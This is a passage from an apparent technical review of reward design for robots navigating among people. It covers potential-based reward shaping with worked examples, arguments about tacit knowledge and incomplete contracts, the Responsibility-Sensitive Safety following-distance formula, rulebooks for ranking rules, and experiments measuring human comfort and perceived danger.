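If the final situation has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀). The same holds if the run never ends and the potential stays within bounds, because γᵀ shrinks to 0. The agent doesn't choose its starting situation, so the hints change the expected return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best.

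Muslimani and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for runs without a time limit, potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all behaviours, including mediocre ones, if and only if the compared runs share the same distribution of starting situations. If the potential is the negative distance to the goal, a run that starts 5 m away receives 5 in hints and one that starts 8 m away receives 8, so comparing them would be misleading.

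Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Such a change may still be harmless in the building where the robot will work, but the designer would have to know something about that building to be sure.

### A robot five metres from its goal

In this example, γ is 0.99 and a robot starts 5 m from its goal and moves in steps of 1 m. The potential Φ is the negative distance to the goal, so it is −5 at the start and 0 at the goal. Each entry in the table is the discounted sum of the hints, excluding the arrival bonus.

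| Behaviour | Reward for approach, no penalty for retreat | Old distance minus new distance | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 4.90 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Wait ten steps, then go | 4.43 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| One step forward, one step back, for ever | 50.25 | 0.50 | 5.00 |

The first kind of hint causes the same problem as in the bicycle example. The agent earns ten times as much reward by stepping back and forth as by going to the goal, and only a very large arrival bonus could offset the difference.

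The usual progress term is the old distance to the goal minus the new distance, and Feng and colleagues use it in their reward. A robot that steps back and forth forever earns 1 − 0.99 + 0.99² − …, or about 0.5. This sum is positive only because each retreat comes one step after the approach before it, so the retreat is discounted slightly more. Going straight to the goal earns 4.90, so this term alone would not make a robot keep stepping back and forth.

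The row for waiting shows a more practical drawback of the plain term. A robot that pauses for ten steps to let somebody pass loses 0.47 under the plain term and nothing under the exact form. The plain term equals the exact hint minus 1% of the remaining distance at every step, so it penalizes the robot for not having arrived yet. A designer might want that penalty, but few who write a progress term are likely to have intended it.

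Under the exact form, each step forward from 5 m to 4 m earns −0.99 × 4 + 5 = 1.04, and each step back earns −0.99 × 5 + 4 = −0.95. If the robot alternates between them forever, the discounted rewards add up to exactly 5. Standing still at 5 m earns 0.05 per step, which also adds up to 5 after discounting. Every behaviour collects the same total, so the robot cannot exploit the shaping reward.

### What happens at the end of a run

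The guarantee requires a potential of 0 in every situation that ends the run. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a 2017 proof of this by Marek Grześ. The negative distance is already 0 at the goal, but a collision can end the run in places where it isn't.

Suppose the robot advances 2 m and, on its third step, hits somebody 3 m short of the goal. If the designer leaves the potential there at −3, the hints add up to 5 − 0.99³ × 3, or about 2.1. The second term is a loss of about 2.9, on top of the collision penalty. The loss would be smaller if the robot hit somebody closer to the goal, which the designer surely did not intend.

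With the potential set to 0, the step into the collision receives a hint of +3, while an ordinary step forward from the same place receives only 1.02. But the hints over the whole run total 5, the same as for a run that ends at the goal, so the task's own arrival bonus and collision penalty determine which run scores higher. The larger hint for colliding matters only to an agent that has not yet learned to look more than a step or two ahead.

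### The ideal hint

The theorem allows any potential, including a useless one. The best choice is the optimal value function V*, where V*(s) is the expected return from s under the best policy. Since the hints from s onward add up to −Φ(s), the optimal value in the shaped task is V*(s) − Φ(s), which is 0 everywhere when Φ = V*. The best action in each situation then has an expected reward of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent can find the best action by comparing expected rewards for the next step alone.

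However, a designer who knew V* would not need to train the robot. If the robot receives a bonus of 1 for arriving and a penalty of 0.5 for colliding, and we ignore discounting and all other terms, V* is the probability of arriving minus half the probability of colliding, both under the best policy. Perfect prior knowledge of progress and risk would therefore already solve the task.

Imperfect knowledge can still help. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, an agent that receives these hints makes the same updates throughout training as an agent without hints that starts with Φ as its value estimates. A potential therefore encodes prior knowledge as a first guess at the value function. Klassen's slides show how Ng and colleagues made such a guess for an open grid, where each step had a reward of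 −1 and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random one otherwise. They estimated that the agent would advance about 0.8 squares per step, so a square 10 squares from the goal had an estimated value of −12.5.

That guess is good because the grid has no walls. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) suggests the same kind of distance, counted along rows and columns, as a potential for solving a maze. This distance would ignore the maze's walls, which make the task difficult.

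### Learning with a poor hint

In the U-shaped dead end, with straight-line distance as the potential and a γ of 0.99, the first three steps of the correct route receive hints of −0.97, −0.96 and −0.95, while staying put receives +0.02 per step. Over a whole run, the hints still add up to the same total for every behaviour, so the arrival bonus makes the correct route optimal. But until the agent finds that route and receives the bonus, the hints reward it for going back to the wall. With the true distance of 10 m as the potential, the first step receives 1.09 and every later step on the route receives at least 1.

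*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) states that the theorem concerns which policies are optimal, not how fast an agent finds them, and that a bad potential can slow learning without limit.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much the choice of potential matters. Their agent had to cross a small grid with a line of lava that had a single opening. It saw only the squares near it, and stepping into the lava ended the run with a reward of 0. They changed nothing but the reward and trained ten agents with each version. When the agent had the wider of two fields of view, the average success rates at the end of training were:

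- 76% without hints
- 61% with straight-line distance in the exact form
- 93% with true distance in the exact form
- 0% with a bonus for approaching the goal and no penalty for retreating

The difference between agents given no hints and those given straight-line distance is well within the noise. The advantage of true distance is better supported, because agents given it also learned faster and the result held with the narrower view. Agents without hints mostly failed because they never found the opening, and following the true distance leads straight through it. The approach bonus failed in all 20 runs across two tasks. The agents went in loops, much as the bicycle had 28 years earlier.

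Khabibullaev and Dandekar also predicted that the zero potential at terminal states would lead inexperienced agents into the lava. During the first 500,000 steps, 22.5% of runs without hints ended in the lava, compared with 28.9% with true-distance hints and 53.3% with straight-line-distance hints. In a simulator, this only wastes time. But if a robot learned among real people, a hint could lead it to hurt someone during training, even if the hint did not harm the final policy.

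In a second task, with an ordinary wall and the narrower view, all ten agents without hints learned to reach the goal, but three of the ten given hints based on true distance never did and went in loops until time ran out. The exact form gives a small reward for standing still. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that this was the cause, so they shifted the potential to penalize standing still. Two of ten agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown. The experiments used tiny grids, one learning algorithm at its default settings and agents that had no memory, so the failure rates will not carry over to robots. They do show that shaping can leave the optimal policy unchanged and still make an agent less likely to learn it.

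Knowledge of obstacles seems to help in larger problems too. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite drone experiments from 2026 in which the success rate at the highest speed was 0% with straight-line distance and about 44% with shortest-path distance. The reward in those experiments did not have the exact form, however.

Other recent work uses potentials that change during training, for instance because they are learned from data. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on a 2012 result that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes. Bahrpeyma (2026), who compared twelve families of methods in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, is more cautious, because modern systems reuse stored experience and rescale rewards during training, and the guarantees hold only under conditions on how they do so. How quickly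 a potential can change without making learning unstable is still an open question.

### Comfort is not a hint

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policies of a task the designer has already specified. This helps with progress, which matters mainly as a means of reaching the goal, but not with comfort if the designer wants considerate behavior for its own sake.

Suppose a designer writes the discomfort penalty as a potential that drops by 1 when the robot enters a person's space and rises by 1 when it leaves. The robot loses reward on the way in and recovers it on the way out. Over the run, a robot that passes through people's space receives the same total penalty as one that keeps its distance, so the penalty has no effect on which policy is best.

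A penalty that makes the robot more considerate must change the best policy, so it cannot take the potential-based form, which is guaranteed to leave that policy unchanged. The theorem therefore cannot be used to choose the size of the penalty or what should trigger it. Multiplying the penalty by ten may make the robot more polite, or it may make the robot hardly move.

The usual discomfort penalty stands for both collision risk and people's feelings. The potential form would keep the collision warning, which is only a hint, from distorting the balance between safety and speed, but it would also cancel the comfort penalty, which is part of the task. Serving both purposes would therefore take two terms instead of a single distance term. Feng and colleagues come close to the risk term when they reward their second policy for each drop in estimated collision risk, which is the potential form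 without the discount. The comfort term would have to be an ordinary penalty, weighted by how much people mind.

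## Philosophical arguments that some knowledge cannot be written as rules

To write a comfort penalty weighted by how much people mind, a designer has to know when they mind and how much. Most adults seem to know this, since they pass strangers in corridors every day without upsetting them, but that doesn't mean they could write it down. Three well-known arguments for doubting that they could are that people cannot put such knowledge into words, that the exceptions to a rule never end, and that a complete statement would take too much work. One simple case is enough to test these arguments: a robot has to pass a person coming the other way in a hospital corridor without alarming anyone.

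### Knowing more than one can tell

Cyclists keep their balance without being able to say how, and some ride well while believing a false explanation. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) used this example in *Tacit Knowing* to introduce knowledge that people have but cannot state. He later wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell".

Polanyi argues that people attend to one thing by relying on many others. A cyclist attends to the ride while relying on small muscular movements, and would lose the knack by concentrating on them. Similarly, people can read the mood in a face but can say only vaguely which signs they rely on. When British police wanted a likeness of a suspect, witnesses chose from a file of 550 facial characteristics, and the resulting picture was still only one clue among others.

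Passing somebody in a corridor takes both abilities. A walker slows a little, turns a shoulder and drifts to one side while noticing whether the other person looks at ease. Most people would have to guess at what distance from the other person they start to move aside.

Reinforcement learning largely avoids the need to describe the movements, because the designer only has to score the result. Randløv and Alstrøm's agent learned to balance on a bicycle, Polanyi's example, by trial and error. Recognition is harder for the designer, because a comfort reward has to score whether the person was at ease, and people judge that by signs they cannot list.

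A rule that people cannot state may still be quite short. Polanyi described experiments in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. Yet the complete rule was just a list of syllables, which the experimenters already had.

Polanyi granted that researchers might find out how cyclists balance, and observed that medical students learn to recognise diseases by practising under a teacher. A computer can also learn from examples. Given enough recorded encounters, each rated for comfort, it can fit a function that predicts the ratings, even if none of the raters can explain them. But the recordings must contain the signs the raters used. If the raters judged by facial expressions and the recordings contain only positions, much of the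 raters' knowledge is lost.

Tacit knowledge therefore supports the claim that people cannot write the formula. It is not proof that no formula exists.

Polanyi went further and held that all knowledge is ultimately tacit, because somebody has to understand how a statement applies. For example, a penalty for coming within 0.2 m of a person doesn't specify whether a walking frame or a drip stand counts as part of the person. But a designer can decide this once and put the decision into the robot's perception software, and the robot can then apply it even if it is a poor decision.

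### Exceptions without end

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wanted to give programs common sense by writing it as sentences of logic. His 1980 paper *Circumscription* described an obstacle called the qualification problem. A rowboat can carry people across a river if it has oars and rowlocks, if these are unbroken and if they fit each other, but someone can always think of another condition. McCarthy imagined a difficult listener who hears a puzzle about crossing a river and objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

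A corridor rule such as "keep right and leave half a metre" can also fail in situations it doesn't mention. A door may open on the right, the person approaching may have a white cane on that side, or a team may come running with a stretcher. The person may also be beckoning to the robot because it is carrying their lunch.

McCarthy proposed writing the rule with a general exception, so that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it. The program then assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. If it is given a new fact, such as a leak in the boat, it withdraws the conclusion that the boat can cross. Ordinary logic does not permit this, because a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more are added.

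With this method, the corridor rule can stay short while the list of known exceptions grows. But a robot that does not know a person is blind will conclude that nothing prevents it from passing as usual. McCarthy acknowledged that such conclusions are correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account.

For a robot, the rule can be stated in finite form, although the qualification problem seems to show otherwise. The robot's sensors can produce only a finite number of readings, so a table with one entry for each would cover every case. The table would be absurdly long, even for the crude ten-beam scanner described earlier. McCarthy's complaint about an "impractical and implausible number of qualifications" is also about length. But if a blind person and a sighted person produce identical readings, no formula based on those readings can treat them differently, and the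 robot needs more information.

Rewards avoid part of the problem because they can score outcomes. A collision penalty applies however the collision happened, so the designer need not list the ways passing can go wrong. The agent discovers them in training if the simulator includes them, but whoever builds the simulator must still think of hazards such as opening doors. Discomfort is harder to score because the robot has no sensor for it. Designers substitute distance, speed or side of the corridor, and each substitute again needs a list of exceptions.

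### A reward as an incomplete contract

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem for decades. A complete contract would specify what an agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world, and real contracts never do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but neither party means it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop.

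Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. Designers fail to imagine some situations, and working through the others takes time and money. Engineers cannot use rewards that no known technique can implement, much as courts cannot enforce terms about things they cannot verify. Designers also leave some gaps deliberately because they expect to revise the reward later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

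People cope with incomplete contracts because society fills the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room and a vase stands in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward does not cover vases. A person whose contract also left out vases would walk around it, because the employer might charge for the breakage, other employers might hear of it, and most people would feel ashamed. Similarly, a hospital porter paid by the delivery still waits for a patient on crutches.

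Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider adding all the missing norms to the reward as impossible as writing a complete contract, because norms depend so heavily on context. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody minds if the robot breaks the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe breaking it will anger the gods. In the corridor, it may be right for the robot to squeeze past someone if it is carrying blood for an operation, though this would be rude if it were carrying clean sheets.

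This argument is mainly about the effort and foresight needed to write a complete reward. It rests on an analogy, and it neither proves that a complete reward is impossible nor estimates how much effort one would take. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), which applies the same idea to language models, also calls complete contracts "practically infeasible", a weaker claim than impossibility. Far fewer situations can arise in a corridor than in human life in general, so an incomplete reward may be good enough there. Hadfield-Menell had also worked on inverse reward design, in which a robot treats the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted.

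Contract theory offers a reason to reduce the weight on progress. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may neglect whatever the tests do not measure, so a fixed salary can be better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car may likewise need a weaker reward for speed, because speed is easier to measure than cooperation with other drivers. But a teacher on a fixed salary may still care about the pupils, while a robot optimizes only its reward. Reducing the progress weight therefore helps only if another term, however crude, rewards consideration for other drivers.

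For the longer term, they propose building machines that can work out which actions a community would punish and assign a penalty to those actions. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can work out what a community would punish. A newcomer model joined a group of models discussing exam questions. The group shared its reasoning only with those who followed an unstated rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Anyone who broke the rule received the reply "No response."

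Newcomers that had only a record of the last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the rule. Adding a component designed to infer norms helped considerably. But when members of the group also had meaningless habits, the models copied those too, even when Wynn and colleagues penalised the models for it. A robot with this weakness might learn from hospital staff to keep right, but also copy their habit of pausing to look out of a window.

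The rules were deliberately arbitrary, so that the models could not know them from their training data. The results therefore provide little evidence about widespread norms, such as not breaking vases. They are more relevant to local customs, which a robot would have to learn on the spot.

### A following distance with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) shows that some common sense about risk can be written as a formula. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They started from the duty of care, the legal requirement to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. What counts as reasonable changes over time, and courts clarify it case by case. RSS turns one interpretation of this duty into mathematics, beginning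 with the common-sense rule that drivers should not hit the car in front.

The worst case is that the front car brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating. The rear driver then reacts and brakes. To avoid a collision, the rear car needs a distance of at least:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, and the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is 0.

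Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The rear driver takes 1 s to respond, during which the rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². At that maximum acceleration, the rear car covers 21 m and reaches 22 m/s before it starts braking. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs another 22² / 8 = 60.5 m to stop, while the front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the safe distance is 36.3 m.

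Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car which keeps this distance, and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too short, will never hit the car in front, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about moving systems, to confirm the result for cars in the same lane.

The formula is exact, but its constants are set by convention. The 20 m difference in the example comes entirely from how hard the rear car has to brake. Assuming the front car could stop instantly would raise the 56.5 m to 81.5 m, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that such caution would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to set the constants, because these determine what drivers may assume about one another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls the resulting line between assertive and aggressive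 driving fundamentally social, since it depends on what a particular society accepts.

RSS also assigns responsibility, which differs from collision risk. In one of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' examples, a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible, although the probability of this was never zero.

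Nor does the formula take any account of feelings. A nervous passenger and a relaxed one get the same 36.3 m.

RSS also covers pedestrians, so it can be applied to the robot in the corridor. For a person standing still, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a response time of half a second, with acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². The person could move 25 cm before reacting and another 25 cm while stopping, so the robot must always be able to stop at least 50 cm away. A robot that rushes past just beyond that distance can comply as fully as one that slows down. For someone running at 10 km/h, they give a distance of about 15 m with the same constants, though applying the standing person's calculation to the runner would give only about 5 m. The robot might not be allowed to move at all in a corridor under the larger figure, but might be under the smaller one.

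Other researchers have since built a reward term on RSS, but the original model is a set of limits on what a car may do. It shows that designers can write down some common sense about avoiding collisions once they agree on what people may expect of one another.

### Ranking rules instead of weighting them

Specifying a following distance does not settle what to do when rules conflict. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposed ranking rules by priority so that designers need fewer weights. Each rule is a function that scores how badly a trajectory violates it. If the rules are in strict order, the planner compares two trajectories by the most important rule on which their scores differ. nuTonomy, the self-driving car company where the researchers worked, used the method in its cars.

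Suppose a person is standing in the right half of a corridor where everyone is supposed to keep right. The robot can wait, squeeze past on the right or cross to the left. If getting stuck is the worst violation, it will not wait. It crosses to the left if clearance ranks above keeping right, and squeezes past if keeping right ranks higher. Censi and colleagues demonstrated the same choice with a car overtaking a stationary vehicle. Swapping the order of the two rules changed whether the car crossed the lane boundary.

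A ranking also provides many exceptions automatically. "Keep right" needs no clause about avoiding collisions if "do not collide" ranks above it. Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules and estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. A strict ranking of 15 rules settles 105 possible conflicts between pairs of rules, and a ranking of 200 settles 19,900. This partly answers McCarthy's problem, but it does not help with circumstances that no rule mentions.

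Ranking objectives in strict priority removes the weights between them but makes their thresholds more important. If the clearance threshold is 50 cm and clearance ranks above path length, a robot that could pass at 49 cm will take a 200 m detour instead. Censi and colleagues recommend learning such thresholds from data, so that cars can adapt to the local driving culture.

Censi and colleagues also allow rules of equal rank, which designers can combine in a weighted sum. In one of their experiments, the weight between two such rules affected the path of a car that had to change lanes near an intersection. Comfort and delay are natural candidates for equal rank, because most people would accept a little more of one to avoid a lot of the other. The robot in the corridor would therefore still need a weight between comfort and delay, which is where the problem of weights matters most. Their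 example hierarchy for a driverless taxi has human safety at the top, with rules that people wrote as formulas, and comfort and progress at the bottom, where the car learns some of the rules from observed behaviour.

A ranking can also put fault above harm. In another experiment, a car travelling at 9.5 m/s could not avoid hitting one of two oncoming vehicles. When all collisions ranked equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake. When collisions that were its own fault ranked as worse than others, it stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed with the vehicle that was on the wrong side of the road.

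Researchers still use rulebooks. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 driving rules as formulas and arranged them in rulebooks that designers can adapt to different situations. To get a single score, they give each rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules below it. With four rules in strict order, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking all the others together. This turns the ranking back into a weighted sum, but only by counting each rule as either kept or broken, so a 1 cm violation gets the same penalty as a 40 cm one.

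Chang and colleagues note that scoring clearance by the worst violation can favour a different trajectory from adding up all the violations. The same issue arises with peak discomfort. Neither a ranking of rules nor a weighted reward determines which method to use.

### From proposals to standards

A status report by the engineering association IEEE (2021) lists both RSS and rulebooks among the models that its working group reviewed for an industry standard. The standard, IEEE 2846-2022, was published in April 2022. According to IEEE's working group on behavioural safety, it defines a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users can be expected to behave, which developers must consider in their safety models. These assumptions cover properties such as speed, braking and response time.

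The standard does not require RSS or rulebooks. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, offers ways to find suitable values for the assumptions. The group has since completed an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025. IEEE notes that neither the standard nor the companion document guarantees that a vehicle is safe overall, and the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction. Comfort does not appear in the published scope of any of the three documents.

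## Experiments on human comfort and perceived danger

To write a comfort penalty, a designer has to decide how close, how fast and on which side a robot can pass people without bothering them. Some researchers have sent robots past volunteers and asked how they felt, and others have asked drivers how dangerous a situation seemed. Their data also show how well a formula can predict such answers. A common measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the answers that a formula accounts for. It is 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the formula does no better than guessing the average.

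A high R² can overstate how well a formula predicts individual ratings of danger, because researchers often average the ratings before they calculate it. Suppose people rate the danger of two encounters from 0 to 10. Half of them give the first encounter a 1 and the other half give it a 5. For the second encounter, half give a 5 and half give a 9. A formula that predicts 3 and 7 has an R² of 1 on the average ratings. But it misses every individual rating by 2 points, and its R² on the individual ratings is 0.5.

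### Personal space around a robot

The best-known numbers come from Edward Hall, who divided the space around a person into zones in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966). The intimate zone reaches to about 45 cm and the personal zone to about 120 cm, with a social and a public zone beyond. Hall based them on observations and interviews, mostly with middle-class adults in the north-eastern United States, and stressed that distances differ between cultures. The zones describe distances between people, but roboticists have applied them to robots, and some have based reward functions on them. Several robot reward functions start to penalise closeness at 0.2 m, which is less than half the width of the intimate zone.

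*Should a small robot have a small personal space?* (2020) tested whether Hall's distance zones shrink when the robot is small. Forty people walked up to a NAO, a 58 cm tall humanoid robot placed at about their eye level. Scaled down to the robot's height, Hall's personal zone would run from 16 to 42 cm. On average, people stopped 48 cm away, near the inner edge of the zone for a full-sized person. The robot leaned back when somebody came very close, which may have affected where people stopped. Participants also chose the distance themselves, and they may dislike a robot that approaches them that closely.

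In *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*, Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022) studied robots that moved past people. Comfort rose with distance, but the uncomfortable region was not a circle, since people disliked a robot passing behind them more than one passing in front, especially if it was humanoid. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Humans and robots need to learn to understand each other*, a summary of Margot Neggers's doctoral research, suggests that this is because people want to predict the robot, which is harder when it starts moving out of their sight.

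However, when Kerstin Dautenhahn's group ran trials in 2006 in which a robot approached people instead of passing them, people liked a frontal approach least and preferred the robot to come from the left or right. A penalty that depends on direction would therefore need to account for what the robot is doing.

Speed matters too. In *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (2022), Neggers's team ran two experiments in a corridor. The first varied the distance and side on which a robot passed a walking person, and the second varied the robot's speed and whether it met the person head-on or overtook them. A review, *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation* (2024), reports that faster robots were generally less comfortable at small distances, and that an upside-down bell curve closely matched comfort in every combination of speed and scenario. In terms of discomfort,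 the curve has the form:

discomfort = A × e^(−d²/2w²)

Here d is the passing distance, A is the discomfort at zero distance, and w determines how quickly discomfort fades with distance. At 1 m, discomfort is 14% of its maximum if w is 0.5 m, a value chosen only for illustration, and 36% if w is 0.7 m.

These results are encouraging for hand-crafted rewards. Kim and colleagues called it impossible to express such knowledge simply in formulas, but they also proposed a bell-shaped penalty, and the experiments support that shape. According to the review, programmers have combined the fitted curves into one function that robot software can use. The same shape carried over between conditions, but the researchers needed new measurements to set the curve's numbers for each one.

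### Differences between people

The same robot behaviour can affect two people differently. Mumm and Mutlu (2011), in *Human-robot proxemics*, had people carry out tasks with Wakamaru, a humanoid robot. The experimenters made the robot either likeable or dislikeable, and it either looked at people or looked away. People who disliked the robot kept further away when it looked at them, while those who liked it kept about the same distance either way.

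A formula that adds a gaze term to a liking term cannot reproduce this, because the gaze term would shift both groups by the same amount. Multiplying the two terms would solve the problem in theory, but the robot would then need data on whether the person in front of it likes it, which a laser scanner cannot measure.

Takayama and Pantofaru (2009), in *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*, found that people with experience of robots keep less personal space around them. A penalty fitted to first-time visitors could therefore keep the robot too far from nurses who have shared a corridor with it for a year, and from the visitors themselves once they get used to it.

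Culture and custom may also affect which side people prefer a robot to pass on. Neggers's team expected Dutch participants to prefer a robot that passed on their left, as traffic does in the Netherlands. A designer in Britain or Japan would have reason to expect the opposite.

According to *SensHRPS* (2025), which tracked people's eyes to detect discomfort, recent reviews found that preferred distances depend heavily on context and on the robot's form, and that people often want more space around taller or more human-like robots. Tasks and ways of measuring also differ so much between experiments that the results are hard to pool, and small samples make this worse. *A personalized robot companion?* (Syrdal, Koay and colleagues, 2007) looked for individual differences among 33 people, and *How social distance shapes human–robot interaction* (Kim and Mutlu, 2014) varied a robot's distance and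 its rank, as supervisor or subordinate, with 32. If an experiment splits 32 people into four groups, each has only eight, and one or two unusually nervous people can noticeably shift the average.

### Predicting comfort in a corridor

Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, directly tested how well movement predicts comfort. They asked 32 volunteers to walk down a corridor 3.2 m wide while a wheeled robot came towards them and passed. An operator steered the robot by remote control, but the volunteers believed it was driving itself. The robot passed half of them five times at 1.4 m/s, about walking speed, and the other half five times at 2.8 m/s. The volunteers rated each encounter from 1 (most dangerous) to 5 (most comfortable).

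Doubling the speed lowered average comfort by about half a point, from 4.04 to 3.56, while ratings within each speed group typically differed from the group's average by about one point. Comfort rose steeply at distances of around 0.5 m and then levelled off. Van Der Meer and colleagues penalised distances below 0.2 m in their reward but used a threshold of 0.5 m in their tests. If the distances are comparable, the test threshold is closer to people's reactions than the training threshold.

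Jafari and colleagues measured six variables for each encounter and calculated how strongly each was associated with comfort, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shortest projected time to collision had the strongest association, at 0.27. Time to collision is the time until two bodies would touch if both kept their current velocity. The smallest distance and the robot's speed each scored about 0.21 or 0.22. The sideways distance when passing and the sharpest curve in the robot's path had no reliable association.

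They then used the data to make simple rules that predict whether a person will give a comfortable rating of 4 or 5. The most complex rule gives up to two points for each of the six variables, for example two for the lower speed, and predicts comfort if the total is at least 4. The table compares the rules on the 145 encounters with complete data. The first row follows from the published counts but is not in the paper.

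| Rule | Correct predictions | People comfortable when the rule predicts comfort | People comfortable when it predicts discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict comfort | 95 | 66% | – |
| Distance of at least 1 m | 82 | 76% | 58% |
| Projected time to collision of at least 0.7 s | 72 | 76% | 61% |
| All six variables | 96 | 78% | 49% |

The rule with six variables was right 66% of the time, which is one encounter better than assuming that everyone is always comfortable. The distance rule did worse than that assumption. A reward has to rank encounters, so the last two columns matter more here than the number of correct predictions. The six variables do help with this ranking, since people were comfortable in 78% of the encounters that the rule favoured and in 49% of the others.

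Even this result probably overstates how well the rules work, because Jafari and colleagues set the points and thresholds using the same ratings they used to test the rules. They acknowledge that a proper test needs separate data. The volunteers were 26 years old on average, mostly familiar with mobile robots and inclined to trust them. Comfort showed no clear trend over the five encounters, so there is no sign that people got used to the robot within one session, but the experiment cannot show what happens over months.

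The experiment also cannot show how good the best possible rule would be. Some of the unexplained variation comes from differences between people, and some comes from one person giving different answers to similar encounters, which no formula could predict. To separate the two sources, the researchers would have had to show each volunteer the same encounter more than once.

### Danger without a collision course

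In the corridor, the robot and the walker were always moving towards each other. Time to collision fails to measure danger when two bodies move in the same direction at the same speed. If two cars drive at 100 km/h with 5 m between them, the gap never closes, so the time to collision is infinite. Anybody in the rear car would rightly be frightened, because if the front car braked at 8 m/s² and the rear car kept its speed, they would collide after 1.1 seconds. A penalty based on time to collision would likewise be zero for a robot that follows half a metre behind somebody at the same walking pace.

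*A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2023) gives a formula for perceived danger. It starts from the smallest change of velocity, by braking, steering or both, that would take the car off a collision course. The larger the change a driver needs to make, for example when coming up behind a slower car, the more dangerous the situation feels. The formula multiplies the size of this change by a factor that grows with the car's own speed, since faster crashes are worse.

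On its own, this measure would still give zero for the two cars 5 m apart. He et al. therefore added an "imaginary" velocity. They assume that people in the rear car picture the front car slowing down and their own car creeping forward. They calculate the size of these imagined changes from bell curves whose widths they fitted to people's ratings. The imagined changes put the two cars on a collision course, so the formula gives a danger above zero.

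The test of this idea used 414 ratings from a driving simulator. In 18 different events, a car merged in front of an automated car and braked hard, and participants rated the danger from 0 to 10. The formula's R² for the average rating of each event was 0.58 without the imaginary velocities and 0.90 with them. Perceived danger thus seems to depend, like collision risk, on what others might do next.

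A much simpler formula did equally well on these events. He and colleagues had fitted it to the same simulator experiment earlier:

danger = 9.384 − 2.473 × ln(gap) + 0.201 × braking − 0.038 × years + 0.470 (for women)

The gap is the smallest distance, in metres, to the car in front, braking is how hard that car brakes in m/s², and years is how long the person has held a driving licence. For a man with ten years' experience and a front car that brakes at 8 m/s², the predicted danger is 3.2 at a gap of 20 m and 6.6 at 5 m. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the gap, each halving of the gap adds 1.7 points. The discomfort penalties in the robot rewards described earlier instead grow linearly as distance shrinks, and only within the last 20 or 25 cm.

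The simple formula includes some differences between people, but they are small. Being a woman adds about half a point, and 20 more years of driving subtract about three quarters of a point.

### The driver's risk field

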